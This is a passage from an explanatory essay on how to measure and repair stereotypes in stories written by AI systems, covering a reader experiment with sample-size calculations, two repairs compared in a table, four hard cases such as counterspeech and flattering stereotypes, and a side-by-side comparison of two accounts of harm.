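A language model could then label the next 100,000 stories, if its labels matched those of the trained annotators on stories it hadn't seen. Sojib and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to record who solved the main problem in each story, without telling it which model had written the story or what age the prompt had specified. A model shouldn't be the only judge, though, because the models in *StereoTales* underrated stereotypes about education and income.

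### Testing readers

The annotators can establish that 80 stories contain a justification, but not that anyone accepts it. To find out, a researcher could give each participant a booklet of ten workplace stories, one of them about Maria the cleaner. That story would come in three versions:

- Her people are better with their hands than with books.
- No school in the city would recognise her teaching diploma.
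- It gives no reason.

The second version tests whether any explanation at all has the same effect. One justification in ten stories is also a realistic amount. If 8% of the assistant's stories contain one, a user who reads ten stories has a 57% chance of reading at least one justification (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

A week later, participants would rate how fair it is that Maria's group earns less than Emily's. The researcher would compare the first version with each of the others. To allow for two comparisons, the researcher could halve the usual significance threshold to 0.025, which raises the 15.7 in the earlier sample-size formula to 19.0. For a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the number of people needed for each version is:

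n = 19.0 / 0.1² = 1,900

That makes 5,700 people. Asking the same question before the booklet would reduce the number, because much of the variation between people is there from the start. If the two answers have a correlation r of 0.7:

n = 19.0 × (1 − 0.7²) / 0.1² ≈ 970

The total falls to about 2,900 people, which means recruiting 3,640 if a fifth of them don't come back after a week. The early question could reveal the purpose of the study, so the researcher should hide it among questions on other subjects.

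Researchers must also choose whether the stories describe a real group or an invented one. Using an invented group would avoid spreading more stereotypes about a real one, but the experiment would then show only whether readers accept a new hierarchy, not whether such text strengthens an existing one.

### Two repairs

The company tries two repairs on separate copies of the assistant. The first changes which jobs the assistant assigns but not how it explains them. The second stops the assistant from explaining jobs by a group's nature, while the jobs it assigns stay the same.

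| Version | Low-status jobs, Maria's group | Low-status jobs, Emily's group | Gap | Stories that explain a job by a group's nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 28 points | 80 |
| Equal job shares | 170 of 500 | 170 of 500 | 0 points | 58 |
| No explanations by nature | 240 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 28 points | 0 |

The first repair removes some explanations as a side effect. Characters from Maria's group have fewer low-status jobs, so at the same 29% rate there are 50 explanations instead of 70, and those for high-status jobs in Emily's group fall from 10 to 8. A report that gave only the gap would make the problem look solved. The second repair removes every passage like sentence B but leaves the gap unchanged. It doesn't fully satisfy the justification account either, since the pattern of jobs could still make the ranking look normal. After either repair, the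 tester would have to run the 500 pairs again to find out whether the careers advice had improved.

Real models may already have undergone something like the first repair. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for five. GPT-2 XL, which predates most of today's post-training, had made 82.0% of its characters men. Yet for all ten models, the order of jobs from most male to most female was closer to people's stereotypes of the jobs than to labour statistics. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training raised the number of women, but GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways. The researchers didn't examine how the stories explained anyone's job.

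The wording of the instruction may matter for the second repair. *StereoTales* found that forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. The company would still need its annotators to find out whether these instructions have the same effects on explanations.

### Four hard cases

Suppose one story mentions that most of a hotel's cleaners are women. This generalisation is accurate for the United States, where women made up 84.5% of housekeeping cleaners in 2024, according to Data USA. On the learning account, the sentence is harmless until someone uses it to judge a person, for instance by steering a woman who applies for a reception job towards cleaning. On the justification account, it is also harmless unless the story adds that women are good at spotting dirt. *StereoTales* separated accuracy from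 harm by also asking its raters whether each pattern was common in real life.

A flattering stereotype is easier to miss. Sojib and colleagues studied 594 stories by three models and found warm portrayals of older people in which younger characters sometimes made the decisions, or in which an ordinary achievement seemed remarkable for someone of that age. Such stories would score highly on a test of tone. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, found a related pattern in 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models: stories for sons had more agency and less communion than stories for daughters. Under the learning account, both patterns can be treated as associations, and the harm would lie in effects such as a care service no longer asking older clients what they want. Under the justification account, the harm comes sooner, if the warmth makes it seem natural for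 others to decide. Compliments needn't all be objectionable under this account. "Maria was patient" only describes her, but "her people were too patient to mind the wages" uses the compliment to excuse the wages.

The third case is a correlation that has no social meaning. Suppose characters from Maria's group wear green coats in 30% of the stories and characters from Emily's group do so in 10%. With 1,000 stories, that difference is too large to be chance. Nobody uses green coats to explain why a group is poor, so the justification account gives no reason to object to the association. The learning account gives slightly more reason to monitor it, because a program that ranked job applicants from descriptions of their clothes could use the coat as a proxy for the group, as a bank's program can use postcodes as a proxy for race.

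The last case is a story that depicts prejudice to criticise it. A manager refuses to train Maria because her people are "better with their hands", and by the end she is running the hotel and he has lost his job. A search for the phrase would flag this story along with sentence B. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this kind of mistake in replies that repeat hateful claims to refute them. GPT-4 treated 20.0% of these replies as using the hateful language rather than mentioning it, and classified 8.9% as hate speech. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. GPT-4 is now old, and a novel's irony may be harder to recognise than a direct reply.

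The annotators' third question is meant for stories like this one. If they answer yes, the text does no harm on the justification account. Some readers may still side with the manager, which a fourth version of the booklet could test. The story does no harm on the learning account either, but a filter that deletes it might. If the company's filter blocked stories about prejudice against Maria's group more often than other stories, her group would get worse service from a tool meant to protect it.

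### The two accounts side by side

The table shows what the tester would do under each account. Where it gives two steps, the tester can do the first from the stories alone but needs people for the second.

| | Learning account | Justification account |
|---|---|---|
| Unit observed | The jobs that each group gets across many stories, then advice or decisions about real people | Passages that rank the groups or explain the ranking by their nature, then readers' beliefs |
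| Standard of comparison | Equal shares for open-ended fiction and employment figures for realistic portrayals; for decisions, the same treatment of people who differ only in group | No such passages, unless the story rejects them; for readers, the same story without the explanation |
| Evidence needed | More mistakes about one group, or worse treatment of it, when people use the system | Readers who find the group's low position more natural or deserved than they otherwise would |
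| Likely error | Approving text like sentence B because the job shares are equal | Condemning a plain fact or a critical story, or assuming that readers accept whatever they read |
| Suggested remedy | Rebalance the associations and check decisions before they take effect | Remove the false explanation, or replace it with the actual circumstances |
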